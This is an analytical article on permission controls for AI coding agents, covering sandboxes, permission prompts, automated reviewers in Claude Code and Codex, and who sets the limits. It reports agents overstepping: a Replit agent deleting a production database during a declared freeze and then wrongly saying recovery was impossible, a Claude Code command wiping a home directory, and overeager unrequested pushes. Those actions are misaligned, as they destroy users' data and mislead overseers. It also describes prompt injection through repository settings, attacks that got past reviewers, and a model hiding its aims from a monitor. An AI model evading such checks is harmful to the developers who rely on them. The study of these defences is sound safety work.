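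*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) measured the trade-off in a small experiment. With a strict sandbox, none of the attacks caused any observed harm, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in one set of tasks and 12 of 24 in another. The failures included legitimate report uploads. When the researchers let the harness deliver requests to an approved service, the uploads worked again, but so did attacks that added a secret to the upload.

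Singh and Srinivasa then tried checking the contents of uploads. A filter that looked for whole lines from the file of secrets allowed all the harmless work, but missed two attacks that sent only the secret part of a line. A stricter rule that accepted only one exact form of report stopped the attacks, but it also rejected harmless reports with slightly different formatting until the researchers made it ignore such differences. They used one model and a handful of tasks, so their numbers may not carry over. But somebody will probably still have to define in advance what a legitimate upload looks like, which is easy for a status report and hard for source code.

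Strong isolation can also hide the agent from the people responsible for it. Companies found that their security software couldn't inspect activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can export Cowork's logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this doesn't replace live monitoring.

### Damage inside the project

Of the cases in which Zhong and colleagues found harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% involved damage outside the project, including system files, personal files and secrets. In the other 58%, the damage stayed inside the project, where a coding agent normally has permission to write.

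For a rough comparison using these figures, suppose that a sandbox prevents all harm outside the project and none inside, and that people answering prompts catch 13.6% of dangerous requests, whether inside or outside the project. The sandbox alone would then prevent 42% of the harm, prompts alone 13.6%, and the two together about 50%. Neither input is precise, but people would have to catch more than two in five dangerous requests to match the sandbox, and the sandbox would have to be badly set up to do as poorly as the testers.

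Damage inside a project is often easier to repair because version control keeps earlier copies, but it doesn't keep uncommitted work. Among the cases where Zhong and colleagues could establish what happened afterwards, 40% involved some permanent loss.

### Replit's production database

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted the live production database of SaaStr, a community for software founders. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Jason Lemkin, SaaStr's founder, had declared a freeze on all changes and told the agent not to proceed without human approval.

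Nobody approved the deletion, but the agent had the access rights to do it. The freeze existed only as instructions to the model. SaaStr counted eleven warnings in capital letters, none of which the harness enforced. Development and live data also shared one database, which SaaStr hadn't realised. After the deletion, the agent wrongly reported that recovery was impossible, but Lemkin restored the data.

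An enforced permission prompt would have held the command until Lemkin answered. He had good reason to refuse any change during the freeze, so a prompt might well have worked. On an ordinary day, he could have approved a command that emptied the database because he believed it was a test database. The text of the command wouldn't necessarily have shown that the database also held customers' data.

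A sandbox around the project's files wouldn't have protected a database stored elsewhere. Network limits could have blocked the connection, but the agent needed that database for development.

Narrower credentials would have stopped the deletion regardless of what the agent tried or what Lemkin understood. Replit has since adopted this remedy. According to its *Development and production databases*, the agent can change a development database but can only read a copy of the live data. Changes to the structure of the development database reach the live one when the user publishes the app. At that point Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a trial on a temporary copy and waits for approval.

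Replit still relies on a person, but it asks for approval at one consequential moment and explains the effects. Even so, a user could approve a change that deletes a column of customer data.

### A deleted home directory

In December 2025, a Claude Code user asked the agent to clean up an old project and lost most of the files on a Mac. Willison (2025) published the command from the user's log: `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three items are project folders, but `~/` is the user's home directory, which holds personal documents, saved passwords and application data.

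It is unclear whether the user approved this command or had turned prompts off, but that matters less for judging the prompt than for judging the user. Unlike `make clean`, this command shows exactly what it will delete, so an attentive developer could have refused it. But the dangerous part is only two characters at the end of a plausible list, and players of Scale X's game missed nearly 12% of obviously destructive commands even though they were looking for threats.

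A similar case shows that avoiding bypass mode isn't enough. In October 2025, the developer Mike Wolak reported that Claude Code had deleted every file Wolak owned, starting from the top of the file system, although Wolak wasn't using bypass mode. Docker describes the report in an article that also promotes its own sandbox.

File limits would have prevented most of the damage in the December case. The operating system would have let the command delete the three folders but blocked it from deleting files elsewhere in the home directory. But the command would have continued after each blocked deletion, and if the project was inside the home directory, as projects usually are, it would have deleted the rest of the project too. Claude Code had offered a suitable sandbox for seven weeks by then, but users had to turn it on.

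Narrower credentials, in the usual sense of passwords and keys, would have made little difference because deleting local files required none. The equivalent would be to run the agent under a separate user account or in a virtual machine, without access to the home directory, which is another way to limit the files it can reach.

| | Permission prompt | Sandbox | Narrower credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
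| Replit database | Might have worked during the freeze | Could block the database only by blocking development too | Would have prevented the deletion |
| Home directory | Depended on noticing two characters | Would have confined the loss to the project | Not relevant, unless the agent had its own account |

### Actions that are permitted but unwanted

More precise limits can reduce the harm that a broad boundary allows. *Lingering Authority* (2026) tested whether agents used files or tools that their task didn't justify at that stage. They did so in every run with full access. A coarse sandbox reduced this only to 86% of runs, since it permitted any action in the accessible area. A system that grants access for one phase of a task and then withdraws it had no violations in 85 runs. The same team designed the system and the test, and a real project would need somebody to state what each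 phase requires.

Even precise limits leave some decisions to the developer. The service that checks pushes from Claude Code's cloud version can reject a push to the wrong branch, but it doesn't establish whether the developer wanted the change on the right one. The developer can review a push to a private branch later and undo it, but has to decide on a push that starts a deployment before it happens.

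A sensible sandbox would therefore contain only what its owner can restore or do without. It would hold no live credentials, and any uncommitted work would have a backup. The agent could work there without prompts, and the developer could review the result afterwards. Requests to act outside the sandbox would be rarer, and the developer or an automated reviewer should consider each one carefully. They would have to compare it with what the developer asked for, because a deployment that the developer requested and one that the agent added on its own initiative can use the same command, address and credentials.

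## Is an automated reviewer better than the person it replaces?

An automated reviewer compares each proposed action with what the developer asked for, and fatigue doesn't affect it. In Anthropic's experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while paid testers blocked 13.6%. It does much worse when the developer's request is ambiguous. Even if it catches more than people do, it isn't clear that anyone is still overseeing the agent when a model gives the approvals.

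### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Anthropic divides the agent's actions in auto mode into three tiers:

- Tier 1 covers actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, and actions that match the user's own allow rules. They run without review.
- Tier 2 covers edits to files inside the project. They also run without review, because the developer can inspect them later through version control.
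- Tier 3 covers everything else, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project. The automated reviewer judges each of these before it runs.

While auto mode is on, Claude Code suspends allow rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code, such as `Bash(python:*)`. Narrow rules still apply, and Anthropic's documentation gives `Bash(npm test)` as an example. The reviewer therefore never checks an `npm test` command allowed by that rule, even if someone has changed the script it runs.

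For the third tier, a fast filter first gives only a yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the filter blocks an action, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before deciding. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees, the filter alone blocked 8.5%, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage also raised the share of 52 real overeager actions that got through, from 6.6% to 17%.

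The reasoning stage relaxes the standard, but it also better distinguishes overeager actions from ordinary ones. If Anthropic had only raised the threshold of a filter with these error rates until it blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, the filter would have caught about 59% of the overeager ones, according to the bell-curve model applied earlier to the browser game. With the reasoning stage, auto mode caught 83%.

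The reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action. It also removes the output of the agent's tools, because hostile instructions would enter through it. When Anthropic tried including both, the reviewer did worse on overeager actions. A version that received only the actions missed the fewest dangers but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

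This narrow view prevents the reviewer from checking some relevant facts. If the agent proposes to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent found it in a list or made it up. It also can't see what an unfamiliar `make clean` will delete. When Wu, Chen and colleagues tested Caper, harm occurred in 14.8% of SABER tasks under auto mode with a substitute reviewing model, compared with 19.7% without any approval. Anthropic has since given the reviewer some of the missing information. For example, before running a command that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code now checks whether there is any and passes the result to the reviewer.

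When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval until the user approves an action. If nobody is available to answer, it can't fall back to manual approval. The blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent carries on.

### How Codex's Auto-review decides

Codex's Auto-review keeps the sandbox and changes only who answers requests to go beyond it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, these requests include commands that need wider permissions, blocked network connections, edits outside the permitted folders and some connector actions. Anything the sandbox already allows runs without review.

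OpenAI's reviewer, Auto-review, is a Codex agent with a narrower job. Unlike Anthropic's reviewer, it receives relevant tool outputs along with the conversation, and it can run read-only checks. It could therefore look up where a job name came from, but it may also read hostile text that Anthropic's reviewer would never receive. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report cases from their own testing in which Auto-review could be misled into approving commands.

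Codex stops the agent's turn if Auto-review refuses three actions in a row, or ten of the last 50 it reviewed. The user can approve a refused action for one retry, but Auto-review checks the retry too. It treats the user's approval as evidence and can refuse again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

Auto-review can't catch harm that stays inside the sandbox, and OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* acknowledges that such harm is possible. Wu, Chen and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison because most of the harms in their benchmarks would never have reached its reviewer.

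### What the vendors' error rates cover

Each company tested its reviewer on its own cases.

| Reviewer | Test set | Dangerous actions missed | Ordinary actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff | – | 0.4% |
| Auto mode | 52 real overeager actions | 17% | – |
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% | – |
| Auto-review | Real requests to leave the sandbox | – | 0.9% |
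| Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% | – |
| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% | – |

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", and it is the most informative figure here because it comes from mistakes that agents really made. It is also imprecise, since it represents about nine missed actions out of 52, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The set contains only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards, so it omits mistakes that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used the set to tune the reviewer, so the rate on new cases could be higher.

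OpenAI's 0.7% miss rate covers three kinds of injected attack. When Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering, the rate rose to 9.8%. They say that most of the additional missed actions weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer.

Trębacz and colleagues also report that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. In their illustration, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox, and manual approval would interrupt the user for the other 720. Auto-review approves 713 of those and refuses seven. The agent finds a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, which leaves three interruptions.

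We can learn as little about the catch rate from that approval rate of about 99% as from the 97% for Claude Code users. OpenAI reasonably presents the rate as a measure of usability. But the company measured it on requests that users had approved, so a dangerous request that both the user and Auto-review approved would count as a success.

Refusals are also hard to interpret. Anthropic says that about 10% of sessions at its customer Gusto include a block and takes this as evidence that auto mode is useful, but some or most of those blocks could be false alarms.

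### Mistakes about consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified that a command would delete something or overwrite shared history, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might tell the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of changes proposed for the main version of a project). A force push, which overwrites the history on the shared copy, is one way to do that, but the user never mentioned it. In other cases, the reviewer took the user's approval of a similar earlier action as permission for the new one.

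Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. By November, its rules required a user's approval to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" was not enough unless the user also named the branch. Each approval covered one action unless the user made it a standing approval. Such rules should prevent some mistaken approvals, but they also require people to write more precisely than they usually do.

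The reviewer treats a prohibition such as "don't push" as a reason to block an action, even when its default rules would allow it. But Claude Code doesn't store the prohibition as a rule. The reviewer rereads the conversation to find it, so the prohibition can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space. Lemkin's freeze on the SaaStr database was such a prohibition, so auto mode could have enforced it only while it remained in the conversation.

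### A test with ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tests how auto mode handles unclear consent. It uses 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel stale computing jobs, restart unhealthy services or remove stored files. The requests vary in how specific they are, how many items they could refer to and whether they concern production systems. In one, the user asks Claude Code to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812", and the queue also holds jobs with similar names that the agent must leave alone. Fixed rules determine which items each request covers.

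The agent attempted 253 changes, of which 142 went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode let through 115 of those 142 (81%, 95% interval 74% to 87%).

Many of these actions never reached the reviewer. When the command the agent expected wasn't available, it often edited the file that recorded the jobs or stored objects. Auto mode treats such edits as ordinary changes inside the project, so all 51 unsafe edits went through. Anthropic exempts edits because developers can review them later, which works for source code but less well for a file that controls live systems.

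The reviewer judged the remaining 160 actions. It blocked 27 of the 91 unsafe ones (30%) and 22 of the 69 safe ones (32%), so overall its verdicts did not distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones. In job cancellation, auto mode blocked 47% of unsafe actions and 11% of safe ones, but in service restarts it blocked one of four unsafe actions and 13 of 40 safe ones. Some of those 13 false alarms came from a single blocked command that the agent retried in pieces.

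Auto mode made little difference to the outcomes. Claude Code completed 32.8% of the tasks safely in auto mode, compared with 29.7% in bypass mode.

These figures don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, while Anthropic's set came from ordinary work. Ji and colleagues also used one model, simulated tools and the April version of auto mode. Anthropic's November rules explicitly block some of the same mistakes, such as shared-cluster commands that affect more than the job the user named, so the reviewer may do better now, though edits inside the project still mostly skip review.

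No people took the test, so it can't show that they would have done better. A developer would at least have known which jobs were theirs, which the reviewer often didn't know, but this would have helped only if the developer read the job's name before approving.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions comes closest to measuring what happens when the automated reviewer replaces the user. Serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic reports that the gap held at every level of severity, but it doesn't give the number of sessions.

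The main difficulty is that both percentages are shares of flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the rate of serious harm across all sessions would be the same in both modes. This could happen because an agent that works for hours without interruption does more that a safety system could flag.

Users chose their own mode, which could also explain part of the gap. Worried developers may have kept manual approval for riskier work, or the early users of auto mode may have been unusually skilled. A fair test would assign the mode at random and count harm across all sessions, including unflagged ones.

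### Attacks on the reviewer

Two outside organisations tested auto mode against deliberate attacks. Both worked with Anthropic, which reported the results.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. It shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which then strengthened the reviewer. The main change was to give it more context, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Over both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

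The exercise shows an advantage automated reviewers have over people. A company can find a weakness in the reviewer, fix it for every user and rerun the test. Warning users about a weakness in their own reviewing would probably achieve much less.

Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review.

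The reviewer may have contributed little to Claude's result, because only 0.09% of attacks on the Claude models succeeded in bypass mode, which runs without it. In Codex's equivalent mode, 19.03% succeeded, which suggests that Auto-review prevented nearly 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, and OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

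Willison described one kind of malicious package that he doubted any version of auto mode could stop. In response, he looked for ways to run agents without access to anything they could seriously harm, which is the argument for using a sandbox. A low attack success rate is reassuring about known attacks, but attackers can keep trying new ones.

### Is a person still overseeing the agent?

One view is that people can oversee an agent without judging each action, as long as they set the rules and hear about exceptions. Trębacz and colleagues claim to remove only "synchronous" human oversight, which leaves room for people to supervise at other times.

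Anthropic's Claude Code team already reviews its own code this way. @IT's *まだPRで疲弊してるの？*, a Japanese trade-press summary of Anthropic's October 2026 account, describes a model that sorts each proposed change by risk. Low-risk changes need no human approval if they pass the automated checks, medium-risk changes need one approval, and high-risk changes need two. From June to September, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share the team had to reverse fell by over 40%. If those figures were exactly double and 40%, the number of reversed changes would still have grown by a fifth. The team tracks reversals and incidents to tell whether it is saving people's time or just moving the work elsewhere.

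Written rules can also meet Sterz and colleagues' conditions better than prompts do. A developer who writes a deny rule decides in advance, with time to think, and doesn't have to be alert when the agent proposes the command. Claude Code checks deny and ask rules before it consults the reviewer, so a mistaken approval can't override them.

The opposing view is that a model checking another model is a safeguard, like a sandbox, but not human oversight. When the agent proposes an action the rules don't cover, no person knows about it, so nobody has the "sufficient knowledge" that Sterz and colleagues require. Much of the policy is also written in ordinary language. A person may have forbidden the agent to touch shared infrastructure, but the model decides whether a particular server counts as shared.

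Hearing about exceptions is of limited help because the user hears only about actions that the reviewer blocked. Suppose again that one action in a thousand is dangerous, and apply Anthropic's error rates to 10,000 actions. The reviewer blocks about eight of the ten dangerous actions and about 40 harmless ones. Roughly one blocked action in six is therefore dangerous, which should keep a person checking them much more alert than ordinary prompts do. The reviewer allows the other two or so dangerous actions, along with more than 9,900 harmless ones. Someone who checked 50 randomly chosen approvals a day would find a dangerous one about every 117 working days. Planting dangerous requests, as airports do with fictitious weapons, would reveal the reviewer's misses much sooner.

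A team arguably oversees its agent if it writes the rules, tests the reviewer and changes the rules after a failure, even if nobody on the team approved a particular command. A developer who uses auto mode because it was the default and has never opened its settings does none of this. Anthropic's staff wrote the rules and a model applies them. This developer may well be safer than one who clicks through prompts, but oversees neither the agent's individual actions nor the system that approves them.

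### When the agent and the reviewer make the same mistake

An automated reviewer is useful only if it catches mistakes the agent missed. If an agent interprets "clean up the PR" as permission for a force push, a reviewer built on a similar model is likely to make the same mistake. The reviewer could therefore miss a larger share of the agent's real mistakes than of the cases researchers invent. Anthropic's miss rates of 17% for real overeager actions and 5.7% for synthetic leaks fit this explanation, although the two sets also involve different kinds of harm.

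As of November, auto mode's reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 5 by default. If that model isn't available, Claude Code usually falls back on the model running the session, so the same model proposes and judges each action. Separating the roles still helps because, as Trębacz and colleagues point out, an agent optimised to finish a task is under pressure to treat approval as an obstacle, while the reviewer has no task to finish. Withholding the agent's explanations from the reviewer removes another way for errors to spread, but neither measure gives the reviewer knowledge that the model lacks.

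Trębacz and colleagues also warn against relying on Auto-review to stop a model that is strategically hiding its aims. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions. If the reviewer were the same model, it might share those aims.

People and automated reviewers make different mistakes. A developer may not understand a long command, but knows what they meant by "clean up" and which jobs belong to a colleague. Since most of the misses Anthropic examined were about consent, a person might add more by answering "Do you want to overwrite the history of this branch?" than by approving or rejecting the command. The agent would have to ask such questions rarely, or developers would start clicking through them without reading.

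Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, but auto mode doesn't always ensure this. Although it blocks production deployments by default, it normally allows pushes to the project's main branch, and in some projects such a push starts a deployment. A developer who wants to review those pushes before they happen has to add an ask rule.

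## Who should set the limits: the user, the employer or the vendor?

Employers can make Claude Code ignore every permission rule their developers have written, including strict ones, such as a rule that it must ask before running `git push`. The vendor and the author of a downloaded project can also configure the agent, so the limits that apply to a developer's agent depend on whose settings take priority.

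### Which settings win

Claude Code reads settings at five levels, which Anthropic ranks from strongest to weakest:

1. Managed settings, which the employer installs and users can't override
2. Options that the user types when starting a session
3. Local settings, which one user keeps for one project
4. Project settings, which are part of the repository and reach everyone who downloads it
5. User settings, which apply to all of one person's projects

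Anthropic's built-in default applies only if no level sets a value, but it still applies to everyone who has never made a choice.

When a setting takes a single value, such as the starting mode, Claude Code uses the value from the highest-priority level, but it combines permission rules from different levels. If a project's file allows `git push` and the developer's own settings deny it, Claude Code checks the deny rule first and blocks the push.

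Codex also combines administrators' command rules with users' rules. According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, the strictest decision applies:

decision = max(user's rule, administrator's rule), where allow < prompt < forbidden

Administrators can use only "prompt" and "forbidden" in these rules, so they can tighten a user's limits but not loosen them. If an administrator requires a prompt for `git push`, a user's allow rule can't remove it, but a user's own ban on pushing still applies.

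Claude Code's option to ignore users' rules lacks this property. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* includes it in a sample company policy. The option removes reckless allow rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, but also a careful developer's ask rule for `git push`, unless the administrator adds that rule to the company's policy.

### Why a repository should only be able to tighten limits

Project settings outrank user settings in Claude Code, which helps a team share its rules. But an attacker could publish a useful library whose repository contains hidden instructions in the documentation and a settings file that selects bypass mode. If the agent obeyed that file, the attacker would have supplied both the prompt injection and the permission to carry it out.

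A file from an unknown author should be able to tighten the user's permissions but not loosen them, because permissions that are too loose can expose the user's credentials, while needless restrictions just waste some time.

Claude Code mostly follows this principle. If a repository's settings select bypass mode, the session starts in Manual mode instead, according to Anthropic's documentation. Claude Code also ignores settings in a shared project file that would change what the automated reviewer blocks. In July 2026 Anthropic extended the second restriction to the local settings file inside a repository, according to Classmethod's *Main Updates in Claude Code v2.1.207* (2026).

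Two gaps remain in the documented behaviour. A repository can still select a mode that lets the agent edit and delete files inside the project without a prompt. It may also be able to move a user from Manual mode to auto mode. If a repository's file selects auto mode, Claude Code ignores that value but then uses the built-in default, which is now auto mode for most sessions, instead of the user's personal setting. A user can avoid this by choosing Manual mode on the command line, which takes priority.

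Codex loads a project's configuration only if the user trusts the project, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*. This prevents a project from silently changing Codex's settings, but the user has to give one broad approval before they have had much chance to look at the project.

The agent could also loosen its own limits by editing a settings file. Codex's sandbox prevents this by making the project's `.codex` folder read-only. Claude Code doesn't let ordinary allow rules approve edits to its own settings, but in auto mode the automated reviewer can approve them, and in bypass mode they go ahead unchecked.

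### What an employer can enforce

An administrator can set Claude Code's starting mode for the whole company, but developers can still switch modes during a session by pressing Shift+Tab, or choose another mode on the command line. To remove auto mode, the administrator has to set `disableAutoMode`. Removing bypass mode takes a separate setting, `disableBypassPermissionsMode`.

Codex distinguishes "managed defaults", which are starting values that users can change until the next launch, from "requirements", which are limits they can't override. One of OpenAI's examples permits only the read-only and project-folder sandboxes and requires Codex to keep asking for approval before going beyond them. If a user tries to start Codex with no sandbox and no approvals, Codex switches to a permitted setting and notifies them. Administrators can also decide whether a person or Auto-review answers the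 approval requests.

OpenAI uses these controls on its own staff, so a developer's answer to a prompt is only one of several checks. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company requires the sandbox, turns on Auto-review and blocks a public text-sharing site. Codex may contact approved addresses freely but needs approval for unfamiliar ones. When security software raises an alert about Codex, another AI agent examines the logs of the original request and the approvals, then sends its analysis to the security team.

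A policy can also fail to reach the agent. Companies can deliver Claude Code's managed settings from Anthropic's servers, through device management software or as a file on each machine. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that contains any policy and ignores most settings from the others, without a warning. Suppose a security team installs a file that stops the agent from reading passwords, and another team later uses Anthropic's console to choose a model. The console outranks the file, so the ban on reading passwords could stop applying. Administrators can set Claude Code to merge the sources, but they have to know that this is necessary.

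Claude Code also skips some of these sources, depending on how it is run. Sessions on Anthropic's cloud don't read files on the developer's machine, and sessions that reach the model through another cloud provider don't fetch the policy from Anthropic's servers.

A failed download can have the same effect in Codex. According to OpenAI's documentation from June, if Codex can't fetch the company's cloud policy and has no valid stored copy, it runs without that policy. Claude Code can also start without waiting for its server policy, but an administrator can make it refuse to start until it has a fresh copy. This setting protects the company's limits but stops work during an outage.

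### How vendors changed the defaults

When Anthropic launched auto mode in March 2026, Claude Code still asked before running commands or changing files unless the user chose otherwise. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) reported that auto mode was available on Team plans and that an administrator had to approve it first.

On 7 August, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans on 14 August. Users who had already chosen another default could keep it, although Claude Code might show them a one-time prompt offering the switch. Enterprise customers and people using Claude Code through the API or another cloud provider stayed on the old default for the time being. Anthropic said this gave administrators time to review the change, and promised to notify Enterprise administrators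 before changing their default.

By November, the new default covered every plan and provider. Administrators who don't want it must now turn it off, whereas in March those on Team plans had to turn it on. Anthropic kept Manual mode as the default for organisations using its configuration for HIPAA, the US health data law.

The table gives the defaults for Claude Code in November and for Codex in June. The Codex settings come from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

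| Agent and setting | Runs without review | Who decides on other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, terminal or VS Code | Reading files, editing the project | Automated reviewer |
| Claude Code, same, HIPAA configuration | Reading files in the project | User |
| Claude Code, scripted run with nobody present | Reading files in the project | Nobody; it refuses the action unless something has pre-approved it |
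| Codex, version-controlled folder | Reading, editing and running commands inside the sandbox | User |
| Codex, other folder | Reading files | User |

Other vendors also differ in how they set up sandboxing. In Zhong and colleagues' comparison, Cursor's sandbox was on by default, while the sandboxes in Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot in VS Code were optional.

Vendors can also withdraw an option. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a developer's blog, reports that OpenAI retired the Codex setting that asked for approval before every change, even inside the sandbox. Users who relied on it now have to write rules for the individual commands they want to check.

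### An experiment with people's own rules

Users could write their own limits in advance if vendors' defaults serve vendors and company policies don't exactly fit any one user. Yan tested this with 113 people in the United States, none of whom worked in the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for the tasks. In the other seven it overreached, for example by buying a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had requested.

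One group approved or refused every action. A second used automated review, in which a model let some actions through and sent the rest to the participant. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

| | Approved each action | Automated review | Wrote rules |
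|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action (95% interval: 8.1 to 32.1 points). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated review group, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Writing rules reduced the number of prompts but didn't reliably save time over the short session.

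Participants left most decisions for later, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. When the assistant then asked, they approved two thirds of the overreaching actions. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules had permitted the other 15.

Choosing "ask" was often reasonable because the categories were broad. The "spending money" category covered both the lounge pass and an airport ride the user had requested, so "never" would have blocked both. A better rule would have allowed only the ride, but the study did not offer that option.

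It is less clear why the rule writers approved more when prompted. People who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts in it, so the answers to those prompts came from more permissive participants. This can't explain the whole result, because the group's block rate was still 20 points lower with automatic blocks included. Setting rules may have made people feel safer, or they may have found the prompts less alarming because they expected them. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

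In the automated review group, the model flagged all seven overreaching actions and only three necessary ones, so 70% of the prompts concerned overreach, compared with 39% in the group asked to approve every action. Yet people in the review group refused no more of the overreaching actions than people in the other group did. Prompts that are more often justified may still need to explain what is wrong. This result doesn't apply directly to Claude Code, whose automated reviewer blocks actions itself.

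The study has several weaknesses. No participant's real money or messages were at stake, and the study took about 11 minutes. Yan also recruited extra participants only for the rules group, which weakened the random assignment.

Developers' rules could work better than these participants' rules because developers can write one for a single command, folder or web address instead of a category as broad as "delete something". They can also reuse a rule for months, so it may be worth spending a few minutes writing it. But developers' rules often allow too much. Yan's participants rarely chose "allow" and instead postponed the decision until the prompt, whereas about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let shell commands run without a prompt.

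People who can write rules don't necessarily use them to set limits, and this is probably the finding that carries over best. Feeling in control is also poor evidence of control, since participants reported high control in all three groups, including the one that blocked the least.

Plain-language categories would also need something to interpret them. Yan built a program that used a language model to assign software tools to categories. In a simulation, a "never" rule missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4% that it should have allowed. Yan considered the program too unreliable to be a security boundary on its own.

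### Few systems give users durable control

Michael and Roesner looked for better designs in 21 permission systems proposed from 2024 to 2026. They identified three aims: making permissions easy to set, expressing them with formal precision, and enforcing them without relying on a model's judgement. Each aim had 11 or 12 proposals pursuing it, but none of the proposals fully achieved all three.

Only six proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. This is a serious gap for coding agents, since a developer may need to revoke access as soon as a test server goes live. Only one proposal treats the agent's provider as a possible threat to the user's privacy.

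The five commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tested in May and June did better at letting people change permissions, but some settings were misleading. When they selected "Needs approval" for a tool in the Claude chatbot, the chatbot still created an email draft without asking. Blocking the tool was the only way they found to turn off this automatic approval. In Cowork, they couldn't use the app to withdraw an old session's access to a folder. Codex's automated reviewer, by contrast, had a visible setting and was off by default.

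These tests cover a single moment in products that change quickly, and outsiders can't inspect all of the internal checks. They still show that users who are offered a setting must also be able to tell what it does and reverse it.

### Who knows the risk

Users know best what they asked for. A developer who tells an agent to "clean up the branches" may be the only one who knows that it was supposed to leave a colleague's branch alone. Michael and Roesner make a similar point about personal data, noting that one traveller may want an agent to send passport details to a specialist booking service while another never would.

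Employers know which databases hold customer records, which servers are shared and what they can restore from backups. The vendor doesn't have this information unless the employer supplies it, and a new developer may not have it either. When auto mode launched, Help Net Security reported that the automated reviewer treated even a company's own storage as external until an administrator listed it as trusted.

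Vendors can learn from failures across all their customers and change the product for everyone, while an individual user may never see an agent delete a home directory. Even in bypass mode, Claude Code by default asks before running a command that it recognises as an attempt to delete the user's home directory, and no allow rule can approve the command. In the terminal, the command doesn't run if nobody answers within two minutes. Users can turn this check off, but only from outside the settings files, so a downloaded project can't do it for them. The check would cover commands like the one that erased a Mac user's files in December 2025, although Anthropic warns that it can miss some.

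### Who gains from looser limits

All three parties gain when the agent works with fewer interruptions. Developers finish sooner, employers get more software, and vendors sell more use of their models. The vendors' gain is the easiest to overlook because vendors present the change as a safety improvement.

Anthropic had evidence for that claim, including the automated reviewer's higher catch rate, but it also had commercial reasons to make it. Anthropic said that auto mode made models designed for long tasks more practical, and that business customers' employees who used it submitted about 25% more code changes for merging. Those users may have been more productive to begin with. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), another Anthropic article, reported that Claude worked nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. That figure measures how much more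 people leave to the agent and doesn't show whether doing so is safer.

A vendor also loses business if its agent destroys customers' data, so it has some incentive to prevent that. But the customer bears most of the direct damage, while the vendor earns extra revenue from every session. An outside test of a new default would be more convincing than the vendor's own, especially for people who never choose their settings.

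The employer bears more of the damage and so has a stronger reason to limit it. But managers who reward developers for output can undermine their own policy. Requiring approval for every production change does little good if deadlines leave no time to read the requests.

### Who can make a limit hold

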